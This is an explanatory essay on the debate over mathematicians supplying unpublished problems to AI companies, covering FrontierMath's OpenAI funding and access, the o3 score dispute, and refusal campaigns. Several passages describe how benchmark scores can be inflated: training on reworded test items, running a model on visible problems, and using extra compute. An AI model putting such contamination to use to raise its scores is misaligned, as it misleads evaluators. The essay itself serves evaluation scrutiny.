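# Should mathematicians give unpublished problems to AI companies? The debate and its effect on mathematical evaluation

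## What mathematicians supply and how it becomes a score

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) test their models on mathematics problems, and research mathematicians write or select many of those problems. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. Companies and researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a marking rule. A model's score is usually the percentage of problems it gets right. Skuse notes in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* that mathematics suits this kind of testing because a computer can often check the work, so testers don't need subjective judgement or expensive trials.

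The hardest benchmarks now depend on supplied problems, which mathematicians write or hand over for testing AI models while the answers are still unpublished. Mathematicians disagree about whether to keep supplying them. Much of the disagreement is about who sees a problem before models are scored on it, and what its author has given up by then.

### Why public problem sets lose their value

In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve in two to eight steps. One asks for the combined capacity of two schools, the first with a single class of 120 pupils and the second with two classes each an eighth of that size. The answer is 150. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92% on the set. The model may have learned to solve word problems, or its training data may have included these ones.

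A test is contaminated when a company has trained or tuned its model on material that includes the test's problems or answers. Language models learn from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web, so a test that anyone can download may well end up in the training data of later models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) estimated the effect by comparing models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on 1,205 newly commissioned problems that closely resembled it. Scores were up to 8% lower on the new problems, though the leading models of the time showed little difference. Contamination can therefore distort the ranking of models as well as their scores.

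Deleting exact copies of the test from the training data does not solve this problem. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that training Llama-2, a small open-weight model, on reworded test questions raised its GSM8K score from 28.7 to as much as 95.3. A score can also be hard to interpret when the test itself has not leaked. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company included the practice portion of GSM8K in GPT-4's training data and checked that the test portion had stayed out. It advises readers to place the score somewhere between performance on an unfamiliar task and full tuning to the benchmark. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports strong evidence that all four models it examined were trained on parts of GSM8K. The signs of memorisation vanished when the researchers kept the wording of the problems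 and redefined only the arithmetic operators.

Contamination creates a demand for secret problems, but even a benchmark that never leaks has to be replaced once it saturates, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. According to Skuse, the best models' scores on MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, rose from about 5% in 2021 to 94.8% for OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Keeping problems unpublished does not prevent saturation. The mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, describes writing problems for the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished expert-level problems that the testing organisation Epoch AI created and runs. The best scores on that tier were indistinguishable from zero in April 2025, about 10% in October, and 90% by the summer of 2026. In May 2026, some five hundred mathematicians and theoretical physicists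 met in five cities to write the next set.

### What a mathematician can hand over

The most common contribution is a problem written for the test, with a final answer that a computer can check. The problem's author knows the answer, as does anyone the organisers share it with. Yang-Hui He explains that answers in FrontierMath's top tier had to be a single exact number of at least about twenty digits, because nobody can guess such a number and nobody has to read a proof to mark it. This makes it practical to mark hundreds of problems, but a model can earn full marks with an argument that no referee would accept if the number is right.

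Epoch AI asked participants in its 2025 problem-writing symposium for problems that tested mastery of a technique from their own research, so each problem contains some of its author's specialist knowledge. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *First Proof* that problems with automatically gradable answers suit reinforcement learning as well as testing. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for each correct result.

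A mathematician may instead hand over a question that came up in her research and that she has solved but not yet published. First Proof, a test run by academic mathematicians, uses questions of this kind. The author and perhaps a few colleagues know the answer, which is a proof. Correct proofs on the same question can differ completely, so experts have to read each response. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a round in which two or three referees judged each submission and the editors then gave it one of four grades, from "essentially flawless" down to rejection. The boundary between the two middle grades, minor and major revisions, depended on whether the referee would trust a competent specialist's repair of the gap without checking it.

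Unpublished questions suitable for testing AI are scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might create and answer a few a year, and each stops being useful as a test once it becomes public. Contributors to the second round had to keep a finished result off the internet, write a complete solution of at most eight pages, and avoid discussing the problem with any AI system outside a controlled setting. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Anna Gilbert recalls the contributors debating whether they should be paid. She writes that mathematicians tend to regard problems as common property and do this work for nothing beyond travel and perhaps food, though a business would certainly pay for it.

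An open problem is a mathematical question that nobody has yet answered, so there is no answer to leak, but marking a solution can be difficult. Some solutions, though, are objects that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a Hadamard matrix of order 668 is a square table of plus and minus ones with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians had looked for one for decades, but a short program can test a proposed table in moments. Epoch AI builds its collection of open problems around such programs, which it calls verifiers. In July 2026 it withdrew two problems because their verifiers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough. A mathematician also confirms each solution before it counts towards the headline figure, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

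Other open problems call for a proof, which a computer can also check if the model writes it in a formal language such as Lean. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. It cannot check whether the formal statement matches the question the mathematician meant to ask, so a person must still translate the question correctly. Epoch AI uses this method for a separate set of problems associated with Paul Erdős, for which a model must produce a complete Lean proof or disproof.

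Mathematicians who supply open problems mostly contribute labour and judgement. A call for proposals on the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown lists what Epoch's paid contributors deliver: an account of the problem's history and significance, the verifier with its documentation and test cases, the exact wording for the model, and a short survey. The fee depends mainly on how complicated the verifier is. The problem itself may have been in the literature for decades, in which case a company can try it without asking anyone. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

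### From an author to a percentage

Suppose a number theorist knows how to count the solutions of certain equations when only remainders after division by a prime matter. She picks an equation in three unknowns and a thirteen-digit prime, so the number of solutions has about twenty-five digits. This is a good problem for a final-answer benchmark because specialists can estimate the number's size, but getting the last dozen digits requires the theory, and no computer could find them by trying every case.

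An independent testing organisation commissions a problem from a mathematician with money from an AI company. At this stage the company knows what sort of problem it is paying for but has not seen hers. It may still own the problem once she delivers it. OpenAI, for example, owns the 300 problems it commissioned for FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

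Epoch offered mathematicians between $300 and $1,000 a problem, depending on quality, according to job advertisements cited by flying buttress, a user of the forum LessWrong. For the hardest tier, it paid $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve, Scientific American reported in *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. Testing a problem on the model sends the text through the company's computers, so this is the first point at which the company may see it. Switching off the option to share data for training helps only partly. Abouzaid and colleagues noted that with the option off, Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for thirty. The organisers of First Proof's second round used zero data retention, which means the provider does not save the text.

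Mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath's hardest tier signed a non-disclosure agreement and could discuss their problems only through the messaging app Signal, in case a language model scanned their email and learned from it. Such an agreement restricts the contributors but doesn't determine what the company may do with their problems, and they may not know. Most FrontierMath contributors believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

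A second mathematician then reviews the statement and the solution. Some mistakes get past this review, and a model that finds the correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted check in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. The corrected version a month later addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Such a check runs the problems through a model again, so the company behind the model may see them unless the terms of use prevent it.

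Once a problem is in storage, access to it depends on the access agreement, the terms covering who owns a benchmark's problems, who may see them and for what purposes. Under a generous agreement, the company receives the problem statement and the full solution. A stricter one reserves a holdout set, which is a group of problems that the company being tested has never seen. Organisations sometimes use "holdout set" more loosely, as in Epoch's plan for 50 FrontierMath problems, which gave OpenAI the statements and withheld only the solutions.

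To run the test, the organisation sends the number theorist's question to the model with a page of instructions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a set-up in which the model may reason at length and run short programs, within a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), before it submits a small piece of code that returns its answer. Most leading models are proprietary, which means that a company runs them and outsiders cannot inspect them. Even an independent organisation must therefore send the question to the company's servers, and the company may see the statement of a holdout problem from the first time it is used. The organisation can withhold the solution, but a company that runs the test itself needs both the question and the solution.

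A program marks each answer in a moment by comparing the submitted number with the stored one. It awards one point or none, with no partial credit for a promising approach. If the organisation runs the program on its own machines, the company does not need to see the solution.

The results are then announced as a percentage. FrontierMath's top tier has 43 problems, of which two are public, so a model that solves 37 of the other 41 scores 90%, and the number theorist's problem is worth about 2.4 points. The percentage doesn't show her equation, her method or any doubts the reviewer had. Headlines can also summarize the results misleadingly. In First Proof's second round, seven of the ten problems received an acceptable answer from at least one of four systems, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions that this is not a 70% score for any single system.

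### Three positions

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) lists 808 members on its *Members* page. They publicly commit not to provide commercial AI companies with technical labour, mathematical knowledge, consultation or publicity. The mathematicians behind First Proof supply unpublished problems to tests that academics control, and they publish the problems, the models' answers and the referees' reports. Other mathematicians continue to work with the companies. Some write problems for benchmarks that companies fund, and others, such as the nine unpaid members of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), advise the companies on how to deal with mathematical research and researchers.

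## FrontierMath: who paid for the problems and who could see them

Supplying problems to AI companies became controversial in January 2025, when many of the mathematicians who had written problems for FrontierMath learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could read most of the solutions. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a record score on the benchmark from a test it had run itself.

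### The commission and the announcement

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. To build the full benchmark, Epoch AI approached several possible funders and settled on OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise and commissioned 300 problems. According to Scientific American, Epoch hired Elliot Glazer, a recent mathematics PhD, to work on the project in September 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed.

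FrontierMath's contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email or upload them to Overleaf or Colab, two popular websites for writing papers and running code. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from January 2025, describes these instructions. Many contributors did not know that OpenAI already owned the problems.

On 8 November 2024, Epoch published its announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which described hundreds of problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. Epoch had tested six leading models, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. Fields medalists Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers had looked at some of the research-level problems, and Tao called them "extremely challenging".

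Neither the announcement nor the first four versions of the accompanying paper named OpenAI. Epoch has since added an acknowledgement and a conflict-of-interest statement to the announcement. Ars Technica wrote that the questions stayed unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them. Epoch had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose its involvement before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before it was ready to present its next model.

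### The launch of o3 and the disclosure

That model was o3, which OpenAI presented on 20 December 2024. According to Coconote's transcript of the launch video, a speaker introduced FrontierMath as "considered today the toughest mathematical Benchmark out there" and stressed that its problems were novel and unpublished. OpenAI reported a score of 25.2% for o3, against a previous best of 2%.

About seven hours before the video, Epoch had posted a fifth version of its paper. The Decoder found the disclosure in a footnote, a single sentence thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The sentence didn't mention OpenAI's funding, its ownership of the problems or its access to them, and people who followed the field closely went on believing that nobody outside Epoch had seen the problems. A thread quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz after the launch listed FrontierMath among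 the test sets that were "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated".

The LessWrong post appeared about a month later. Its author, who writes as meemi, had heard second-hand that OpenAI could see the problems and answers, and objected that contributors had never had the chance to consider this. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) describes meemi as an Epoch contractor. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post, writing, "Our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work." He explained that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the source of the money, or OpenAI's access to the data, until around the launch of o3.

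Epoch then published a fuller account of the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems and received the statements and solutions for all but 50 of them. For those 50, the planned holdout set, it would get only the statements. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or solutions with anyone else. OpenAI's competitors therefore had no comparable access.

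The 50 problems were supposed to let Epoch check OpenAI's results independently, but the set was not finished in January 2025. Besiroglu's reply on LessWrong had referred to it as though it already existed. Glazer, however, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing the set and had not yet verified OpenAI's 25% score. Nobody had a finished set of unseen problems to check that score when OpenAI announced it.

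OpenAI's promise not to train models on the problems was weaker than the rest of the arrangement. Besiroglu described it as a "verbal agreement", and Epoch's clarification does not mention training. Some readers pointed out that a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. It can run many experimental versions of a model on the problems and keep the changes that raise the score, which a promise not to train does not rule out. OpenAI's Nat McAleese said publicly that the company "did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3". His statement covered more uses than the verbal agreement, but it applied only to those two models.

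One LessWrong user offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse to put the promise in writing. A FrontierMath contributor answered that a written promise would not be very reassuring either, because outsiders might be unable to check it and people often train on data without noticing. The user agreed, but thought it would at least expose OpenAI to more legal risk if a whistleblower later showed that the company had broken it.

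### What the contributors had been told

Epoch had told some contributors that an AI company was funding the work, without naming it, and had told many others nothing about the funding. The agreement with OpenAI kept Epoch from naming the company, but by Epoch's own account it could have told every contributor that the sponsor was an AI company.

Some contributors guessed who the sponsor was. Lionel Levine, a mathematician who wrote problems for the benchmark, recalled that "it was clear reading between the lines that the project had an industry sponsor", and that OpenAI was the obvious candidate. He worried that the project would do more to make AI capable than to make it safe, and he drafted an email withdrawing from it but never sent it. He later thought he had been right to stay because he had learned from working on something with a direct effect, even if he could not tell whether the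 effect was good.

Levine was commenting on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post, which argues that a number of contributors might have refused to take part if they had known about the funding and the exclusive access. Meemi said this was definitely true of some. Nobody has published a count. The objection came mostly from people concerned about the dangers of advanced AI. They saw value in a test that warned the public when models became very capable, but worried that a test OpenAI could run whenever it liked might help the company build such models sooner. Meemi also pointed out that many people will work for less at a non-profit than on a project that OpenAI has commissioned.

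The number theorist Kevin Buzzard had a different complaint, which was that he felt Epoch had tricked him into telling *Science* that if AI could get anywhere on the dataset it would be "game over for mathematicians". His complaint after the o3 announcement was partly about the mix of problems. About a quarter were at the level of mathematical olympiads or undergraduate courses, half were of medium difficulty, and only the last quarter were the research-level problems that Tao and Gowers had seen. OpenAI did not say which problems o3 had solved, so a score of 25% could in principle have come entirely from the easiest quarter, though Glazer's remarks at the time suggested that o3 had solved some harder problems too.

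### The defence

Jason Rute, an AI researcher who works on theorem proving, thought the critics were much too hard on Epoch. In *Open open benchmarks* (Ericson and Rute, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum, he acknowledged his own conflicts of interest and agreed that Epoch had made "a huge mistake" by keeping the arrangement quiet. But he argued that people had for years loosely trusted OpenAI and Google when the companies said they tried not to train on public benchmarks such as MATH. He saw no reason to withdraw that trust because OpenAI had early access to one more set of problems, and he expected the results to stand "more-or-less under scrutiny".

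Others who knew the benchmark well shared his view of the score. Glazer believed that OpenAI had not trained on the problems and had no incentive to lie about its internal results, but said that Epoch could not yet vouch for those results. Even *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* doubted that OpenAI had trained on the problems, arguing that the dataset was too valuable to waste on memorisation. One LessWrong commenter noted that o3 launched only a few months after the project began, which left OpenAI little time to use the problems in developing the model.

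Rute's comparison has a weakness, because everyone knows that a company could have seen a public benchmark and can discount its score. When OpenAI presented o3's score, most of the audience believed that OpenAI could not see the problems. Rute was also reassured by a holdout set that OpenAI had "never seen", but the set was unfinished and OpenAI was due to receive the problem statements.

Joseph Myers, in the same discussion, attributed the mistrust to the two professions' different habits. Mathematicians normally name their funders and are wary of results announced without a paper. AI companies often announce results in a blog post or video, and several had collected training material in legally or ethically doubtful ways. He therefore thought it natural to suspect that a company with access to some data might train on it. He preferred tests in which the organisers use each problem only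 once and never give it to the people building the models.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Fortune that OpenAI's presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful" and was designed to make the company look closer to human-level AI than it was. He also asked OpenAI to say whether it had trained directly or indirectly on the FrontierMath material. Nobody in the dispute produced evidence that it had.

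### Two scores for o3

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch ran its own test. BusinessGhana reported that the model scored around 10%, far below the 25.2% OpenAI had announced in December 2024, but that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

The two tests differed in several ways. First, they used different versions of the model. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the released version for speed and cost, Candid.Technology reported. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a separate reasoning test, calls the December model "o3-preview" to distinguish it from the released version.

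OpenAI may also have let the December model do far more computing on each problem. A model of this kind can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem many times and choose among the results. On ARC Prize's own test, for example, the preview model scored 76% with limited computing and 88% once the foundation lifted the limits. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the surrounding software that lets a model run programs and check its work. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a smaller model called o3-mini scored 20% on FrontierMath with eight tries at each problem and 32% with a tool for running Python code.

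Finally, the problems were not the same. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that OpenAI used the 180 problems that existed in late November 2024, whereas Epoch used a later set of 290. This difference doesn't seem to account for the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the later set contained all 45 of those problems and o3 failed every additional one, it would still have scored almost 16%. Epoch had by then moved ten problems into a public sample, and if o3 had solved all ten, the figure would fall to about 12%. The released model did slightly worse than that, so some of the difference probably came from the model or the way it was run.

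These differences are enough to explain the gap without a leak, but they don't rule one out. Epoch could not repeat OpenAI's test because it did not have the December model, the scaffold or the computing budget. It could establish that the o3 available to customers solved about one problem in ten under Epoch's conditions, a narrower result but perhaps a more useful one for those customers.

### Tier 4 and the Berkeley meeting

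By January 2025 OpenAI had commissioned a harder set of problems. Epoch promised that this time all contributors could learn about industry funding and data access before they took part, and that it would publish this information. The original 300 problems became Tiers 1 to 3 of the benchmark, and the new ones became Tier 4.

Recruiting was slow at first, according to *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (Asok 2025), which the mathematician Aravind Asok wrote with help from five colleagues. Epoch wrote to mathematicians offering money for problems, but many did not know the organisation and found the messages dubious, or were not interested in the money. To speed things up, Epoch brought about thirty mathematicians together in Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May 2025. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* lists five judges, one for each of the fields into which the participants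 were divided, including Ken Ono for number theory and Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, for algebraic geometry.

Scientific American called the meeting "clandestine", which Asok disputes. Attendance was by invitation, but Epoch had advertised the event on social media, and the non-disclosure agreement covered only information about the problems that participants were to deliver. Epoch paid for participants' travel and lodging and gave each of them $1,500 for attending, separate from the $7,500 reward for a problem that o4-mini could not solve.

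This time, the symposium's website disclosed that OpenAI was funding FrontierMath and had access to the problems "for evaluations", except for a set that Epoch would hold out. Unlike the contributors in 2024, mathematicians who read the site could consider these terms before applying.

Participants spent most of the first day testing draft problems on the models. Ono told Scientific American that he watched o4-mini solve a question he considered suitable for a PhD in about ten minutes. By the end of the weekend, the group had found ten problems it could not solve. Asok gave a less enthusiastic account, in which some correct answers came from solving a much simpler related problem instead of the one posed. The models were good at finding references and applying standard methods, but they could not draw or manipulate a simple diagram of a knot. Many participants also felt that a model could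 solve every problem they had written without understanding the mathematics. One geometer found it hard to write an interesting problem with a single checkable answer.

Tier 4 has 50 problems, two of which Epoch made public. OpenAI received 28 of the other 48 with their solutions, and Epoch withheld both the statements and the solutions of the remaining 20. These terms are stricter than those for the lower tiers, where OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems and the solutions to all but 53. However, the Tier 4 holdout is not fully isolated from OpenAI, because participants tested their problems on an OpenAI model while writing them.

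Epoch AI also became more open about its dealings with other companies. When it tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, it disclosed that xAI had paid for the evaluation and provided computing credits. It said it had not signed a non-disclosure agreement and would publish the results whatever they were. Epoch sells any party access to the verifiers for its later collection of open problems, so no company has an exclusive right to the verifiers. OpenAI still owns the original 300 problems.

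### From 2% to saturation

The table below lists the scores from the first announcement to September 2026. Most come from Epoch AI's own tests, including those it reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The score for o4-mini is from Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026).

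| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | under 2% | – |
| December 2024 | o3, preview version (OpenAI's test) | 25.2% | – |
| April 2025 | o3, released version | about 10% | – |
| July 2025 | o4-mini | – | 6.3% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 88% (revised) |
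| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% (revised) |

The test conditions also changed. In November 2025 Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens per problem because they were increasingly running out. In June 2026 it replaced the benchmark with the corrected version, which dropped seven Tier 4 problems. According to Digital Applied, scores rose across the board after the revision while the ranking of the models stayed much the same, so part of the jump to 88% reflects the repaired problems. But the repairs don't explain a good part of the jump, because AgentWiki reports that Google's "AI co-mathematician", a system that coordinates several AI agents, had already reached 48% on Tier 4 before the revision.

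Because Epoch knows which problems OpenAI has seen, it can compare a model's scores on the two groups. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1 to 3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others, as one would expect if access had helped. On Tier 4 the difference was reversed, with the model solving seven of the 28 problems that OpenAI had (25%) and 11 of the 20 it did not (55%). Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro had shown a similar pattern on Tier 4 in October 2025, when five of the eight problems it solved in two runs were among the 20 that Epoch held out. These results fit Rute's expectation that the scores would hold up, but they concern later models and cannot show what happened with o3.

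A problem can also be easier than its author believed. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one Tier 4 problem, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which solved 40 of the 41 private problems in the revised Tier 4, or 97.6%. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounded this to 98% and called the tier saturated, sixteen months after the meeting in Berkeley. Its section on scientific discovery quoted Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who spoke of the end of one era and the start of another.

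## The case for refusing to supply problems

In January 2025 some of FrontierMath's contributors objected to terms that nobody had told them about. By autumn 2026 a much larger group of mathematicians was refusing to work with AI companies on any terms. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which mathematicians at all career stages run collectively, announced its founding on 12 September on Proofs and Prompts, a blog about AI and mathematics. Its main goal is to protect mathematics and mathematicians from AI companies, whose actions it calls "increasingly destructive to our discipline, to the environment, and to society at large". On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal had published a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*).

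### What members promise

Membership in the Association for Human Mathematics is free and public, and open to the mathematical research community from graduate students upwards. Members agree not to provide commercial AI companies with "technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation, or publicity". They also agree not to publish mathematical texts that an AI model has generated, including papers, books, referee reports, lecture notes and teaching materials, and to tell collaborators about both commitments.

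Members can also join an "AI-free caucus" and commit to not using AI models to find proofs, explore examples or pose research questions. Only this optional third commitment restricts the use of models in research. A mathematician who has made just the first two may still ask ChatGPT for a proof, provided she writes up the result herself.

The first commitment doesn't mention benchmarks, but a problem with a worked solution is mathematical knowledge on any ordinary reading, and reviewing other people's problems is technical labour. It doesn't mention pay either, so giving a problem to a company would break it just as selling one would. The founding announcement states the promise more loosely, as "not to work for AI companies", which a reader could take to mean only jobs and contracts.

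Non-profit organisations are a harder case because the commitment covers only "commercial" companies. Epoch AI's *Consultation General Terms and Conditions* describes Epoch as a non-profit, so someone who writes a problem for it is not, on the face of it, working with a commercial company. But OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 FrontierMath problems, so anyone who wrote one was providing mathematical knowledge to OpenAI through Epoch. According to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI also finances a programme at the Simons Foundation, a private funder of research, so a similar question could arise there.

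The association had 808 members on 8 October 2026, 532 of them in the AI-free caucus. By 21 October it had 1,008 members, 654 of them in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus. About a third of the members had not promised to avoid AI in their research, although the French site Developpez.com reported that more than a thousand mathematicians had, under the headline *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*. Membership is only a personal pledge and does not bind any journal or university.

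Much of that growth followed the association's first public clash with OpenAI. On 6 October the company released more than 700 files of mathematics, including what it presented as solutions to well-known problems. The association replied the next day with the *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), which Terence Tao reposted on his blog. The statement said that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", called the release "a demonstration of power", and urged mathematicians "to discontinue their work with OpenAI". This appeal was broader than the membership commitment in addressing all mathematicians, but narrower in naming a single company.

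### Working for companies with different aims

The Association for Human Mathematics mainly argues that mathematicians should not help companies whose goals are "not aligned with the mathematical community". It holds that mathematical progress requires human expertise, which people develop by writing and thinking carefully. If models produce the mathematics and other models read it, fewer people acquire that expertise. On this view, a mathematician who helps the companies works against the conditions that made her own training possible.

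Supplying a problem is a clear example of such help. The problem often draws on the mathematician's own research, so few others could write a replacement, and it gives the company specialist knowledge that its own staff cannot easily provide.

The association adds a second reason, which would apply even if AI posed no threat to mathematics. It cites the AI industry's "grave societal, environmental, and economic impacts" and says of its members, "we strive not to be complicit". People who object to complicity do not usually claim that their refusal will stop anything. A chemist may decline to work on a weapon while knowing that another chemist will take the job. The argument therefore does not depend on companies needing any particular mathematician, although it gives no reason to think that refusing will help.

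The argument's weak point is its claim that AI companies and mathematicians have conflicting aims. They disagree about a good deal, but both want correct proofs, and a company that hopes to sell its models to mathematicians has some reason to make them useful. Mathematicians also referee papers for commercial publishers without pay. Those who refuse to supply problems could answer that publishers need mathematicians to keep writing papers, whereas AI companies sell something that can write them instead. This is a good answer when the mathematicians' work helps a model produce mathematics. It is less convincing when they supply a test problem that the models fail, because the public then learns of a weakness that the company might prefer to hide, although the company may also learn what to improve.

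The October statement offers some evidence that companies do not listen to the mathematicians who work with them. According to the association, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence opened its first advisory statement by saying that leading AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. OpenAI then released results of that kind while, in the association's words, claiming to derive its legitimacy from the group. To mathematicians who refuse to supply problems, this looks like cooperation that made the company more respectable without giving mathematicians any control. But this is one episode, and the association is relying on advice that its own members could not have given, because they have promised not to act as consultants.

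### Lending a reputation to advertising

The Association for Human Mathematics lists "publicity" among the things its members will not provide because, in its view, the industry has chosen mathematics to advertise its products "regardless of the consequences to our discipline". The argument depends on three premises: that companies use mathematical results to promote their models, that mathematicians who take part make the promotion more convincing, and that the promotion does harm they should not contribute to.

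The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* describes what that harm might be. At the Mathathon, which Caltech planned to begin hosting on 30 October 2026, participants would try to solve open research problems by prompting language models. Anthropic and OpenAI were to supply two million dollars in AI credits. "AI companies see research mathematics as an advertising opportunity," the letter says. It accuses the companies of racing to announce proofs for the prestige, leaving mathematicians to check, explain and sometimes discredit the results without pay or credit.

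The letter is mainly about AI-generated theorems, but its complaint also applies to benchmarks. OpenAI could introduce FrontierMath as the toughest mathematical benchmark because specialists had written difficult problems for it and Fields medallists had called them difficult. If OpenAI's own engineers had written the problems, a score of 25.2% would have impressed fewer people.

Most contributors, however, make a benchmark harder without lending it their reputations. A company's announcement gives one percentage for problems written by dozens of people, and the audience doesn't know who they are. The case for refusing is therefore stronger when a company wants a quotation, an endorsement or a well-known guest at a launch than when it wants an anonymous problem.

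A mathematician who supplies benchmark problems cannot count on a fair chance of embarrassing a company that decides when the public hears of its involvement. The first FrontierMath scores were low enough to be poor advertising for any company, so a contributor might say that she was helping to measure the models and that the result could have gone either way. But OpenAI's contract kept Epoch from naming the company as the sponsor until around the time OpenAI had a record score to announce.

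### Giving developers a target

The mathematician Jason Polak objects to good benchmarks as such, regardless of who owns them or whether companies advertise with them. In a blog post updated in November 2025, *FrontierMath: Another dangerous tool to advanced AI*, he calls the creation of FrontierMath "extremely dangerous" because a rigorous test gives developers an attractive target. He expects this to motivate them to make AI more capable, and he believes that AI is dangerous and has no net benefit. His argument does not depend on OpenAI having paid for the problems, which the post does not mention.

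Polak also rejects the usual defence of measurement, which is that society has to study AI to manage it. On Epoch's website, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, praised its work for bringing clarity to the development of AI. Polak calls such statements misleading. He thinks that industry studies AI only to make it safe enough for the public to tolerate, and that benchmarks will assist the kind of regulation that helps large corporations put AI into everyday life. On this view, when a benchmark reveals a danger, companies fix the problem and reassure the public, and the technology spreads further rather than slowing down.

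He accuses the contributors of "a complete lack of wisdom" and sees them as academics who enjoy abstract problems without taking responsibility for the practical use of their work. Beyond withholding problems, he wants governments to ban commercial AI development and academic programmes in machine learning, and all machine-learning code to be deleted.

Benchmarks plausibly speed up development, since developers can use them to choose between versions of a model, and OpenAI presumably expected some benefit from the problems it commissioned. The size of the effect is much harder to determine, because the steep rise in FrontierMath scores doesn't show how quickly the same models would have improved without the benchmark.

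Polak treats the danger of AI as "already clear" and offers no evidence for it in the post, so his argument will persuade only readers who already agree. Someone could refuse to contribute on milder grounds, without wanting to destroy all AI, if they shared Lionel Levine's worry that FrontierMath would do more for AI's capabilities than for its safety. They would still have to decide whether an early public warning is worth the help the benchmark gives developers, and Polak is confident that it is not.

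### Losing control of a problem

Another reason to refuse is that an author cannot control what happens to a problem after handing it over. FrontierMath is a good example, where many contributors had handed over their problems before Epoch AI set out who owned the problems and who could read them. The association does not make this argument for refusing in its founding announcement or October statement.

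One argument for refusing is that an author usually cannot take a problem back. She can correct a mistaken theorem in print, but if a company trains a model on her problem, she is unlikely to find out and has no practical way to undo it. The company's reasons for restraint may also weaken with time. While a benchmark still separates the best models, the company that owns it has a motive not to train on the problems, because doing so would spoil the test. Once the benchmark saturates, that motive largely disappears, but the company still has a few hundred difficult problems with worked solutions.

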